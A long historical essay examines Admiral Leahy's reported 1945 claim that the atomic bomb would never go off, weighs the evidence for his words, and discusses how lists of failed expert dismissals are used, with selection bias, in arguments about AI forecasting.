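# Admiral Leahy's prediction that the atomic bomb would never go off, and its use as evidence about expert forecasts

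## What Leahy said in 1945 and how we know it

William D. Leahy (1875–1959) was an American admiral who served as chief of staff to Presidents Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman. In the spring or early summer of 1945, he told Truman that the atomic bomb, which the United States was building in secret, would never explode. The first one exploded in New Mexico on 16 July. Leahy had worked with naval guns and explosives for much of his career, and he cited that experience as the basis for his opinion. His remark is a dismissal, meaning a forecast that a technology will not work or is too far off to matter. It now appears in lists of failed predictions, which some writers use to argue that experts who dismiss advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be just as wrong. Leahy's doubt is well documented, but there is less evidence for his exact words than one would think from the lists.

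### Leahy, Truman and the secret project

Leahy graduated from the US Naval Academy in 1897 and commanded a battleship's forward turret in the Spanish-American War. Gunnery became his speciality. He taught physics and chemistry at the Academy for two years, served as gunnery officer to the Pacific Fleet, and after 1918 directed the Navy Department's gunnery exercises for three years, according to Wikipedia's *William D. Leahy*. From 1927 to 1931 he headed the Bureau of Ordnance, the office in charge of the Navy's weapons and ammunition. He led the Navy from 1937 to 1939, then governed Puerto Rico and served as ambassador to Vichy France. Roosevelt recalled him in July 1942 as chief of staff. He presided over the Joint Chiefs and selected the military papers the president saw each morning. When Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, Leahy offered to resign, but Truman kept him on.

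The Manhattan Project was the American programme to build an atomic bomb, which gets its energy from splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt that Germany might develop such a bomb. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organised American science for the war. According to Notre Dame Magazine's *A Momentous Rush to Judgment*, Roosevelt authorised him in 1941 to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), the government's history of the project, credits Bush with the two major decisions on which further planning depended. General Leslie Groves ran the project for the Army, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists assembled the first bombs. The encyclopedia article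 *Truman, Harry S* puts the total cost at $2 billion and the workforce at 100,000.

As vice president, Truman knew next to nothing of this. In a passage from his memoirs, reprinted in the same article, he says he learned of the project only after he became president, and Groves said much the same in an interview kept by Voices of the Manhattan Project. Truman's first full briefing came on 25 April 1945, from Groves and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. The historian Wellerstein writes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes and centered on a 23-page memorandum by Groves, and that Truman complained that he did not like to read papers. Stimson brought a shorter memorandum of his own. In its opening line, quoted in Hamby's *Truman and the Bomb*, he predicted that the weapon would "in all probability" be complete within four months.

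### The text and its date

Leahy's remark is on page 11 of *Year of Decisions* (1955), the first volume of Truman's memoirs, where Truman describes how he learned about the bomb. Stimson mentioned a powerful new explosive to him after his first cabinet meeting, and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him a little more. Bush later came to the White House and gave Truman a scientist's account, with Leahy in the room. "That is the biggest fool thing we have ever done," Leahy said. "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

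Truman gives no day for Bush's visit, but his memoir lets us date it to the spring or early summer of 1945. It came after the first hints from Stimson and Byrnes, so after about 13 April, and it must have come before Truman sailed for Europe in early July, since he was in Germany when news of the test reached him. The famous briefing of 25 April is a poor match for Truman's account, which involves Bush and Leahy, because Stimson and Groves gave that briefing.

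The version of the remark cited to page 11 begins "That is the biggest fool thing", while others begin "This is". The difference doesn't affect the meaning, but it suggests that people have been copying the line from one another and not from the book. Shortened versions are more misleading because they keep only the prediction. They omit the first sentence, and with it the fact that Leahy was judging an enormous project that was already nearly finished.

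### One listener, ten years later

The sentence comes from one listener, Truman, who published it a decade after he heard it. Memoirs written so long afterward are prone to error, and his gets a closely related event wrong. Truman writes that Stimson flew to Potsdam, where the Allied leaders were meeting, the day after the July test and brought the full details with him. According to Wellerstein's documents, Groves wrote his report on 18 July, a courier carried it to Germany, and Stimson, who was already there, took it to Truman on the 21st. The error is small, but a memory that merged several days into one scene could also have turned a grumbling conversation into a quotable line.

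Leahy kept a diary, and an entry for the day of Bush's visit would settle both the wording and the date of the remark. Open Library's catalogue entry for his papers lists diaries among them. But citations for the remark trace back to Truman's book, not the diary. An often-quoted diary entry from those weeks, dated 18 June, is about the terms on which Japan might surrender.

There is better evidence on what Leahy already knew. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records a White House meeting on 22 September 1944 between Roosevelt, Leahy, Bush and Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser. Roosevelt told the others that Leahy had "recently been given full information" on the project. The group then discussed secrecy, the physicist Niels Bohr's ideas about disclosing the work, and whether Britain and America should share the subject after the war. Bush recorded no opinion of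 Leahy's on any of these topics, so the memorandum cannot confirm that Leahy was a sceptic in 1944. But Leahy and Bush had already attended one meeting with a president about the bomb, so it is believable that both were present in 1945, as Truman's story has it. Leahy had also known about the project for more than six months by the time Bush described it to Truman, which makes it hard to excuse his remark as a startled first reaction.

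The strongest support comes from Leahy's own memoir. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, he admits his "original error in discounting the effectiveness of the atomic bomb" and attributes it to his long experience with naval explosives. People rarely invent mistakes of their own, and Leahy cannot have been responding to Truman's memoir, because his own appeared in 1950, five years earlier.

The two accounts are less independent than they look, however. Truman wrote the foreword to Leahy's *I Was There*, so he could easily have read Leahy's admission before writing his own version. Both accounts include Leahy's appeal to his expertise in explosives. Leahy may have made that appeal in 1945, or Truman may have taken it from the book and, in good faith, added it to his memory of what Leahy said. We can't tell which from the texts alone. Truman published his version while Leahy was alive to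 contradict it, which makes outright invention slightly less likely.

### Three claims that writers run together

Leahy is said to have held three opinions about the bomb: that it would not explode, that it would do less than its makers promised, and that its use on Japan was wrong and unnecessary. The evidence for these opinions varies in date and strength.

Truman is the only witness to the famous sentence in which Leahy said the bomb would not explode. In *Robert G. Nixon Oral History Interview, November 4, 1970*, Hess (1978) asked the journalist Robert Nixon, who had covered the White House for the International News Service, whether he had heard that Leahy did not expect the device to go off. Nixon answered, "I don't recall, but he probably didn't." He was guessing, fifteen years after Truman's memoir had made the story public, so his answer does not help show that Leahy said those words.

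Nixon did have a first-hand memory that bears on the second claim. He was aboard the cruiser *Augusta* with Truman's party, on the way home from Potsdam, when the news of Hiroshima arrived on 6 August 1945. He took Leahy aside on deck and asked what he thought of the bomb. Leahy "sort of pooh-poohed it", called it "just another weapon", and talked about Nobel's discovery of dynamite, as though the bomb were one more step in the development of high explosives. Nixon recalled being surprised, "if not appalled", since the reporters already knew that the bomb equalled 20,000 tons of TNT and had levelled a city. He gave this account 25 years later, but it describes a conversation he took part in, and it agrees with what Leahy published. *As Leahy Saw It*, Neumann's review of Leahy's memoir, notes that Leahy remained sceptical of the weapon's killing power even after the announcement about Hiroshima.

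A related story also supports this second claim. On 2 August 1945, four days before Hiroshima, Truman and his advisers called on King George VI aboard the British warship *Renown*, and Leahy is supposed to have told the King that he still did not expect much of the bomb. The Truman Library (1945) has a photograph of Leahy in the boat that took the party to the *Renown*. In his diary entry of 5 August, transcribed by the Truman Library (1945), Truman wrote that the King was very much interested in "our new terrific explosion", but he did not mention Leahy in that passage. The diary indicates that Truman and the King talked about the bomb, but neither document confirms that Leahy voiced a doubt.

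The story is still plausible, because in Nixon's account Leahy belittled the weapon only a few days later. But by 2 August, more than two weeks after the test, Leahy could no longer have believed that the bomb would not go off. Groves had reported the test's yield (the energy released, given as the weight of TNT that would release as much) as 15,000 to 20,000 tons, and Truman had consulted Leahy, among others, about using the weapon. If Leahy said anything sceptical to the King, it was about how much damage the bomb would do in war, so retelling the conversation as a second "never go off" confuses two different forecasts.

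The third claim, that the bombing was wrong, is Leahy's best-known view and the easiest to misdate. The source for it is the 1950 memoir. A newspaper report from March 1950, Papers Past's *A-Bombing of Japan Was Needless*, gives his position that Japan was already close to defeat, that the bomb was of no material help in the war, and that by using it first the United States had adopted "an ethical standard common to barbarians of the Dark Ages". Some accounts date this opposition to the summer of 1945. Spartacus Educational's *William Leahy*, for example, says he tried and failed to talk Truman out of the bombing. The historian Barton J. Bernstein looked for evidence of that and found none. On his reading, Leahy raised no political or military objection before Hiroshima, and his moral objections came only after the war.

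Part of the later view does date from 1945. In his diary on 18 June, Leahy wrote that Japan's surrender could already be arranged on terms that Japan would accept and that would protect the United States. At a White House meeting the same day, he questioned the Army's casualty estimates for an invasion. So he did think before Hiroshima that the war might end without a landing. This was a judgement about Japan, and he drew no conclusion from it about the bomb at the time. He was willing to voice moral objections. According to the 1950 report, he also recalled urging Roosevelt in 1944 to reject a biological weapon against the Japanese rice crop because it would violate every Christian ethic.

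Leahy's technical doubts may help to explain why he made no such protest about the bomb. An adviser who expects a weapon to fail, or to be only a somewhat larger explosive, has little reason to fight over its use. This is an inference, and no document states it. It suggests that Leahy made his prediction before Hiroshima and came to his moral objection afterwards. In Truman's account, the sentence after "the biggest fool thing we have ever done" shows that Leahy called the project foolish because he thought the bomb would not work, not because he thought it immoral.

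### How sure we can be

Leahy almost certainly underrated the bomb badly. He said so in print, Nixon heard him underrate it, and Truman's story agrees with both. He also very likely said something scornful about it to Truman before the July test and cited his experience in ordnance. His exact words are much less certain, because the quotation reads like a story told many times and Truman may have borrowed part of it from Leahy's own book.

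The word "never" has the weakest support, because only Truman reports it. Leahy admitted that he discounted the bomb's effectiveness, which could mean either that he predicted it would fail or that he expected it to go off but disappoint. The safe way to quote the line is to say that Truman remembered Leahy saying it.

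## Why an expert in explosives got the atomic bomb wrong

Leahy blamed the mistake on his training, and in his 1950 memoir he cited his speciality in gunnery and his time as head of the Bureau of Ordnance. He did have real expertise in gunnery. Before he took over the Bureau in 1927, he commanded the battleship *New Mexico*, whose crew won competitions in gunnery, engineering and battle efficiency, according to Plunkett Lake Press, which sells the memoir as an e-book.

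People who quote Leahy's admission usually leave out what follows it. In the longer passage, which Kennesaw State University's *Testimony of Akira Onogi* includes with other readings on Hiroshima, he argues that "bomb" is the wrong word for the weapon. He calls it "a poisonous thing" that kills more by radioactivity than by explosive force. This is also a mistake, since most of the people who died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki died of burns, blast and collapsing buildings. Leahy conceded that he had misjudged the weapon, but partly by deciding that it wasn't really an explosive, so five years after the war he still seems to have underrated the explosion.

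### Chemical and nuclear energy

Every explosive that Leahy had handled was chemical. When TNT detonates, the bonds between its atoms break and new ones form. This rearranges the atoms' outer electrons but leaves their nuclei unchanged. One molecule of TNT releases about 10 electron volts (a unit of energy used for single particles).

In a fission bomb, a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium and splits it into two fragments, which repel each other and fly apart. Each split releases about 180 million electron volts almost at once, along with two or three neutrons. If more than one of those neutrons, on average, splits another nucleus, the reaction grows with every generation. If the number of splits doubles each generation, about 81 generations are enough to consume a kilogram of uranium. Each generation takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole process takes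 less than a millionth of a second.

A molecule of TNT and an atom of uranium-235 happen to weigh nearly the same, 227 and 235 atomic mass units. The comparison between them therefore holds pound for pound as well, and it comes to about 18 million to one. The yield of a kilogram of uranium-235 follows in three steps:

- A kilogram contains (1,000 ÷ 235) × 6.02 × 10²³, or about 2.56 × 10²⁴ nuclei.
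- At 180 million electron volts (2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ joules) each, they release about 7.4 × 10¹³ joules if all of them split.
- A ton of TNT counts by convention as 4.18 × 10⁹ joules, so the kilogram equals a little over 17,000 tons of TNT.

No real bomb splits all its nuclei. In his report on the July test, which Wellerstein reproduces with a line that censors removed from most archival copies, Groves wrote that the bomb held about 13½ pounds (6.1 kilograms) of plutonium inside some 5,000 pounds of high explosive. Plutonium releases about as much energy per kilogram as uranium, so complete fission would have produced the equivalent of around 100,000 tons of TNT. Groves estimated 15,000 to 20,000 tons. If the plutonium supplied all of that energy, only about one kilogram of it split before the explosion scattered the rest.

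The device used two and a half tons of high explosive to squeeze the plutonium. The explosive contributed the equivalent of about two and a half tons of TNT to the yield, or less than one part in 6,000. An ordnance officer inspecting the device would have recognised nearly all of it by weight, but those parts supplied almost none of the energy.

Leahy's experience had taught him that a weapon's power depends on how much explosive it carries, a rule that worked very well for chemical explosives. Chemists could improve the filling, but the best military explosives of the Second World War were less than twice as powerful as TNT. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki weighed about 10,000 pounds, according to the National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified documents. By Leahy's rule, a bomb of that weight could match ten tons of TNT at most, so a promise of 10,000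 tons would have sounded to him like a mistake in arithmetic. The rule had held for his whole career because every weapon he had dealt with worked by the same chemistry, so its success was no evidence about nuclear explosions.

### What an ordnance officer could reasonably doubt

Much of the bomb could still fail, and some of it was within Leahy's field. The project had two designs. In the gun type, an ordinary propellant charge fires one piece of uranium down a barrel into another. In the implosion type, a shell of high explosive crushes a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to sustain the chain reaction. Plutonium needed implosion, the harder method, because it emits neutrons on its own. In a gun, these would start the reaction before the two pieces had come together, and the bomb would fizzle.

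Implosion required 32 separate charges to go off as nearly as possible at the same instant, according to a soldier who tested the switches at Los Alamos, in American Heritage's *General Lemay Meets Fat Man*. Gates (2016), in *Trinity Test & Project Alberta Goes To Tinian*, a memoir by another Los Alamos veteran, recalls that success was not certain for this reason, and that the firing mechanism was much more complex than the gun-type bomb's. The laboratory's scientists argued in *Memorandum On Test Of Implosion Gadget* (1944) that they needed a full-scale explosion because of "the incompleteness of our knowledge". No laboratory could reproduce the temperatures and pressures inside the bomb, and they expected the pressures to vary somewhat erratically from one firing to the next.

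Everyone who worked on weapons also knew that new ones produce duds. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (1965), Groves described a wartime argument over the proximity fuze, a radar-like device that set off a shell when it came near its target. Bush wanted the Army to fire these shells at German troops, but the general whose approval he needed feared that the enemy would copy the fuze. Bush and Groves assumed that the Germans would eventually find an unexploded shell, and argued only that the war would end before Japan could use the discovery.

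So Leahy had good grounds to say that the first plutonium bomb might well fail. But his claim that the bomb would never go off was much stronger, because it required both designs to fail, and keep failing, for reasons the engineers could not fix. The engineers trusted the gun design so much that they planned no full test of it. It was also closer to Leahy's own field, since its central part was a short cannon. If he knew about this design, his knowledge of guns should have made him more confident in the project. Roosevelt said in 1944 that Leahy had received full information, but we don't know whether that included the designs.

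### What the builders expected

The people building the bomb wrote down their forecasts, so we can compare them with what happened. Parsons (1944) is especially useful because William Parsons, like Leahy, was a naval ordnance officer. He ran the ordnance work at Los Alamos and had earlier tested proximity fuzes with the Pacific fleet, so he had seen new weapons fail. In May 1944 he told Groves that implosion was "definitely possible of accomplishment" and might, "with good breaks", produce a bomb of 1,000 tons or more by the end of that year. Implosion did work, but it took longer than he had hoped.

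Bush did better in September. According to Notre Dame Magazine, he told Stimson that a bomb equal to about 10,000 tons of high explosive could be demonstrated before 1 August 1945. The test came sixteen days before his deadline, with a yield one and a half to two times his figure. He also warned that the American and British monopoly would last no more than three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Bush was not optimistic about every use of atomic energy. He recorded that at the White House meeting that month, with Leahy present, he and Lord Cherwell said they expected no important industrial use for perhaps ten years. Britain opened the first large nuclear power station in 1956.

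The builders were much less sure about the size of the explosion. Seven months before the test, the men choosing the fuze setting did not know the yield to within a factor of ten. In December 1944, William Penney, a British physicist at Los Alamos, warned that the bomb might have to go off as low as 500 feet above its target, just after a colleague had proposed 1,500 feet or more. *Height of Burst of the Gadget* (Penney, 1944) attributes part of the gap to the yields they had assumed, which were 10,000 tons for the colleague and 1,000 tons for Penney. The best height for a blast grows with the cube root of the yield, so a tenfold difference in yield changes the height by a factor of 2.15.

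By spring the range had narrowed. In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, the memorandum he took to Truman on 25 April, Groves (1945) expected the gun bomb to be ready about 1 August. Scientific difficulties had ended an earlier hope of an implosion bomb by late spring, and he expected that type to yield only 4,000 to 6,000 tons. He estimated 5,000 to 20,000 tons for the weapons in general, and possibly 100,000 in the long run.

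Stimson (1947) wrote in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* that nobody could be certain the bomb would work before a full-scale explosion, but that success by midsummer had seemed "exceedingly probable". Although he wrote this after the event and in defence of the bombing, he had told Truman nearly the same thing in April 1945. The soldier who worked on the switches also remembered, 56 years later, that by May the plutonium bomb had seemed likely to work.

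The scientists had not ruled out failure either. The physicist Isidor Rabi later explained that one objection to demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese was that a dud would only stiffen their resistance. Because the scientists took this possibility into account, I read "exceedingly probable" as no more than a strong expectation.

After the test, Groves (1945) reported in *The Test* that it had succeeded beyond "the most optimistic expectations of anyone". He was exaggerating, since the yield lay within or near the general range he had given Truman, but it was two and a half to five times what he had predicted for implosion. The gun bomb, which had not been tested, then exploded over Hiroshima with a yield of about 15,000 tons, and the Nagasaki bomb yielded about 21,000. The builders had also underestimated their weapon, but by a factor of a few, whereas Leahy had expected little or nothing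 from it.

### LeMay on Tinian

General Curtis LeMay also found the numbers hard to believe. He directed the bombing of Japan, including the fire raids that had burned large parts of its cities. Before Hiroshima, he visited the hut on the Pacific island of Tinian where the Los Alamos team was preparing the plutonium bomb. The soldier who tells the story in American Heritage was in the darkroom during the visit, but his colleagues told him afterwards that LeMay had been completely sceptical of the bomb's power and plainly thought he was among "highbrow nuts".

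This testimony is second-hand and was published more than half a century later. LeMay's own account is milder and describes indifference rather than disbelief. *Day 34 Book Excerpt American Arsenal* (2015) quotes him as saying he understood that the bomb would make a "big bang" but that the news "didn't make much of an impression on me". In both accounts he failed to grasp how large the explosion would be, so his case is closer to Leahy's remarks after Hiroshima than to Leahy's prediction that the bomb would not go off.

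LeMay's experience explains it in much the same way. He judged bombing by the number of aircraft it required. A B-29 could carry about ten tons of bombs, so a single weapon with the force of 15,000 tons would equal the loads of 1,500 planes, more than he could send out on any one night. He knew as much as anyone about destroying cities from the air, but all his experience was with ordinary bombs.

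### Adjacent and relevant expertise

When Leahy told Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, the physicists with the relevant expertise expected it to work, and they were right on the main points. Some leading physicists had doubted in the 1930s that anyone would get useful energy from the nucleus, but physicists had changed their minds by 1945, with good reason, since Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago had run a controlled chain reaction in December 1942. Leahy's expertise was in conventional explosives, an older, related technology. His remark therefore doesn't show that "the experts" said the bomb would not work, though people who retell it often take it that way.

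We can tell that an expert's field is only "adjacent" to a forecast before we know whether the expert was wrong, by splitting the forecast into parts. Leahy's forecast depended on whether a chain reaction can release enormous energy, which is a question for nuclear physics, and whether 32 charges will fire together, which is a question for ordnance. His experience bore only on the second question, and a failure there would have meant delay, since the engineers could try again. A background in naval ordnance did not by itself produce the mistake. Parsons had spent his career in the same field and did not make it, but he worked beside the physicists every day.

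A more serious objection is that the builders had a stake in whether the bomb would work. Anyone who thought it impossible had little reason to join the project, and those who did join had spent a great deal of public money. In March 1945, according to Notre Dame Magazine, Roosevelt told Stimson he was concerned about criticism that the scientists had sold him a "lemon". Stimson replied that every leading physicist, including Nobel laureates, was hard at work on it. This was limited reassurance, because Germany might have been building a bomb too, and a physicist who gave the project one chance in ten might still have thought it worth joining. The dated forecasts are better evidence, because events could have proved them wrong.

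Leahy seems to have shared Roosevelt's suspicion, at least later. He wrote in his memoir that the scientists and others wanted to use the bomb because of the vast sums spent on it. If he already thought so in 1945, he may have discounted what they told him as salesmanship. No document from that year confirms this.

All this is much easier to sort out now than it was for Truman, who had been president for only weeks and had no scientific training. One adviser, a civilian engineer, said that the bomb would work, while another, the country's most senior naval officer, said that it would not. The device was called a bomb, and its makers measured its power in tons of TNT, so an expert in explosives must have sounded to a layman like the right person to ask.

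Stimson, who had overseen the project for years, was not much better placed to judge the science. In the 1965 interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves recalled using simple one-page drawings to explain atomic structure to him on a flight to Tennessee. Stimson told him that he couldn't understand a word. On another occasion Stimson called him "Doctor", and when Groves, an Army engineer, objected, Stimson insisted that he was a scientist as well as a general. Stimson still reached the right conclusion about the bomb because he trusted the right people.

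Truman could have asked Leahy which part of the bomb would fail without knowing any physics himself. The answer would have shown whether Leahy was talking about detonators or about nuclei. Nothing in Truman's account suggests that he asked. He didn't need to, because the money was mostly spent and a test was coming within months. Roosevelt had no such test to wait for when he had to decide, in 1941 and 1942, whether to fund the project, so he had to rely on what his advisers told him.

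## How the quotation is used, and what a hand-picked example can prove

Most people who know Leahy's remark probably read it in a collection of failed predictions rather than in Truman's memoirs. Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky published a book of such quotations, *The Experts Speak*, in 1984, and many websites now offer shorter collections. A typical one is Listverse's *Top 30 Failed Technology Predictions*, from 2007, which credits a Wikipedia article called "Failed Predictions" for its material. Leahy is number 11, in the wording that begins "This is". The entry is fairer to him than the shortened versions of the quotation are, since it keeps both sentences and adds that he later admitted the error.

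Nearly all the other entries are dismissals too, but of very different kinds. Some are about whether a thing would work, like Lord Kelvin's statement that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. Others are about whether anyone would want it. The film producer Darryl Zanuck, for example, expected people to tire of television within six months. The compiler doesn't seem to have checked the entries closely, because one has Kelvin calling X-rays a hoax in 1883, twelve years before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them. The radio pioneer Lee de Forest appears as both the target of a dismissal and the source of one. In 1913 an American prosecutor accused him of fraud for saying that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic, which it did in 1915. In 1926 de Forest declared that no one would ever travel to the moon and back, regardless of all future advances.

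### Leahy's companions in the argument about AI

Leahy's remark seems to be rare in writing about AI, although people who write about AI often turn to nuclear history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear technology. The lessons Hatz reports from the bomb's early years concern the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret, Soviet spying, and the failure of the postwar plan for international control, rather than experts who said the bomb would fail.

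The writers who do argue from failed dismissals cite those of the physicists Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi and of Wilbur Wright, rather than Leahy's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI, used all three in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*. (Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already taken the title of his essay for the website Edge, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), from Rutherford. The philosopher Toby Ord repeated the three cases in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. They are better examples for this purpose than Leahy because Fermi and Wright were working on the technology they doubted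 and Rutherford led the field that nuclear energy came from, while Leahy was an expert only in a neighbouring field.

Ord writes that when eminent scientists confidently deny that a technology is possible, we have reason to be sceptical of the technology, "but not to bet our lives against it", because their track record isn't good enough for that. The researcher Michael Aird (2020) quotes this claim in full in *Failures in technology forecasting?* before criticising the evidence for it.

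Yudkowsky thinks major developments often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to some of the people who will build them. He argues that someone who says "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do this", and that this feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He grants that people who said flight was decades away were right when it really was decades away.

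Russell claims less than either. He wrote in 2014 that none of this history proves AI will be a disaster, and that he needed only a convincing argument that the chance of disaster isn't negligible. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI* (2019), he wrote, "We cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity."

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made a much bolder claim. His First Law holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) opened a discussion of Russell's book on AI with the law, while admitting to being half-joking. Taken seriously, the law is a claim about how often such scientists are wrong, which a list of only their errors can't establish.

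### Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

In a speech on 11 September 1933, Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard is supposed to have thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day, while crossing a London street. Rutherford seems to have meant what he said. *Lord Rutherford of Nelson, His 1908 Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2008) quotes him from the same year as believing that we were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough to give it commercial value. But another expert, the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked with him on radioactivity, had long taken atomic power seriously.

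Rutherford was right about the method he knew. He and his colleagues split lithium by firing protons at it, and so few protons hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released. Szilard's chain reaction would use neutrons instead. Rutherford had inferred from the failure of one method that every method would fail. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, call this the standard trap in trying to show that a technology won't happen, because the forecaster has to rule out every way of building it, including the ways nobody has thought of yet.

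Russell wrote that the gap between an authority's "impossible" and the idea that overturns it may be a matter of hours. That is true of Szilard's idea, but he did not yet know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin split uranium only five years later, and Fermi's reactor in Chicago first ran nine years after Rutherford's speech. Aird finds more complications in Ord's footnotes. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong, so the timing was no coincidence. There is also some dispute about when Szilard had the idea and how much of it he had worked out. Rutherford may have been hiding what he saw as a possible weapon, in which case he was misleading the public and his remark tells us nothing about his skill as a forecaster. Ord answers that the public still couldn't trust what the leading authority told it. That seems right, but it is a lesson about trusting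 experts' public statements rather than about how well experts forecast.

Fermi's case changes most when examined closely. In 1939 he told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When asked what he meant, he said ten percent. Isidor Rabi, who was there, objected that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia. Yudkowsky includes the number, restated as 90 percent confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Ord gives it only in a footnote. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an 80,000 Hours page for a podcast interview, omits it. In that version, Fermi says only "remote possibility" and is running a reactor four years later.

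Fermi's 10% was not a bad forecast. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% happen about one time in ten, and Aird points out that this may have been one of those times. Fermi gave the actual outcome a fifth of the probability that someone who said 50% would have given it, but a hundred times the probability that someone who said one in a thousand would have. To learn more about his judgement, we would need a run of his forecasts, chosen without regard to how they came out.

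Several readers told Aird that this is too lenient on Fermi. One argued that a listener who hears "remote" and thinks "one in a million" is just as badly misled as if the forecast had been wrong, and that this matters a great deal if AI researchers use such words in the same way. Aird agreed that the problem is real but noted that it is easy to fix by asking for a number, as someone did in 1939.

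The Wright story has much the same weakness as Leahy's. In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. So the source is one man's memory of a remark from seven years earlier, recounted after he had become famous for succeeding. Aird suggests that Wright may have invented the remark, improved it over the years, or said it in frustration without meaning it as a forecast. The brothers went on building gliders, so he can't have believed it very firmly. Even if he did, it was a private comment, and is weak evidence of what experts say in public.

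Aird also quickly checked the first and last quotations in a web list of people who had called flight impossible. The first held up. For the last, the first page of search results seemed to contain only other sites repeating it without a source.

### How little a list of failures tells us

Even if every story were accurate, the larger problem would be selection bias. This means drawing general conclusions from cases chosen for how they turned out. People who collect failed dismissals look for failures, or remember the ones that suit their argument. The bias is especially severe for dismissals because a single event can disprove a "never", but no event can confirm it. People therefore don't collect correct dismissals, such as those by engineers who said that an inventor's perpetual-motion machine would not run.

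The likelihood ratio, the standard tool for weighing such evidence, measures how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Aird compares two extreme hypotheses, that experts' technology forecasts are right 99% of the time and that they are right 1% of the time. He thinks people looking for failures would be almost equally likely to find a few under either hypothesis.

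Invented numbers show why. Suppose experts issued 10,000 dismissals between Napoleon's day and the 1980s, roughly the period the Listverse entries cover. That is about one a week for the whole world, so the true figure is probably higher. If only 1% proved wrong, that would still be about 100, more than three times what a compiler needs for a list of 30. If 99% proved wrong, there would be 9,900 to choose from, and the list would look the same. The table compares this with two other situations.

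| Evidence | Probability if 1% of dismissals fail | Probability if 99% fail | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search of 10,000 dismissals turns up at least 30 failures | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | about 1 to 1 |
| A search of 200 dismissals turns up at least 4 failures | 0.14 | nearly 1 | about 7 to 1 |
| Four dismissals drawn at random are all failures | 0.00000001 | 0.96 | about 96 million to 1 |

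The four random draws are such strong evidence because each one multiplies the ratio by 99, so the small sample is not the main trouble with the AI writers' examples. Aird accepted a reader's point that even a single observation can teach us a lot about something we know nothing about. But this is true only if nobody chose the observation for its result.

The middle row shows that hand-picked cases can still provide some evidence when the pool is small. The pool of eminent scientists who publicly dismissed a technology that went on to change the world is much smaller than 10,000, though nobody has counted it.

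### Two replies to Aird

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on a study of sudden technological jumps for the research group AI Impacts, argued that hand-picked examples can be informative when they come from a small pool. If there have been 100 important technologies, and two of them, aircraft and nuclear weapons, took almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies have done so, however we came to notice those two. Kokotajlo thought both might belong in the top 20, which would raise the minimum to 10% for that group.

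This is a good point, and Aird said he wished he had thought of it. It depends on the two cases being real surprises, and the secrecy around the bomb makes that case unusual. Kokotajlo's figure is also the share of major technologies that came as a surprise, whereas Clarke's question was how often experts' dismissals prove wrong. Suppose experts dismissed 20 of the 100 major technologies shortly before they arrived, and also dismissed 1,980 ideas that came to nothing. Then 20% of major technologies would have surprised them, but only 1% of their dismissals would have been wrong. So Kokotajlo's argument supports Yudkowsky's claim that AGI may arrive without a clear warning much more than it supports the claim that sceptics are usually mistaken.

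Another reader objected that Aird had too much freedom to explain failures away. The reasons for discounting them were that Rutherford provoked his own refutation, Fermi expressed himself badly, the bomb was secret and Wright was speaking privately. A determined critic could find a similar fault with almost any twentieth-century forecast, so no expert would ever count as mistaken. Aird said the objection had improved his thinking, though he still considered the biased selection more important. I think the objection is correct, and it applies equally to people who excuse failed promises. The solution is to decide what counts as a forecast, and as a failure, before looking at the outcomes.

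### The list of broken promises

The Listverse page places Alex Lewyt, the president of a vacuum-cleaner company, directly above Leahy. Lewyt said in 1955 that nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners would probably be a reality in ten years. His expertise was limited in roughly the same way as Leahy's, because he knew vacuum cleaners but the difficult part was the reactor.

He is nearly alone there, but it's easy to compile a list made up entirely of people like him. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do this to show that the argument from failed dismissals "can be mirrored". They mention flying cars, moon bases, commercial hydrogen cars and cures for cancer, all of which experts promised too soon. Some of their examples come from Clarke himself, whose table of future inventions included fusion power, weather control and the colonisation of other planets, none of which had arrived by 2020.

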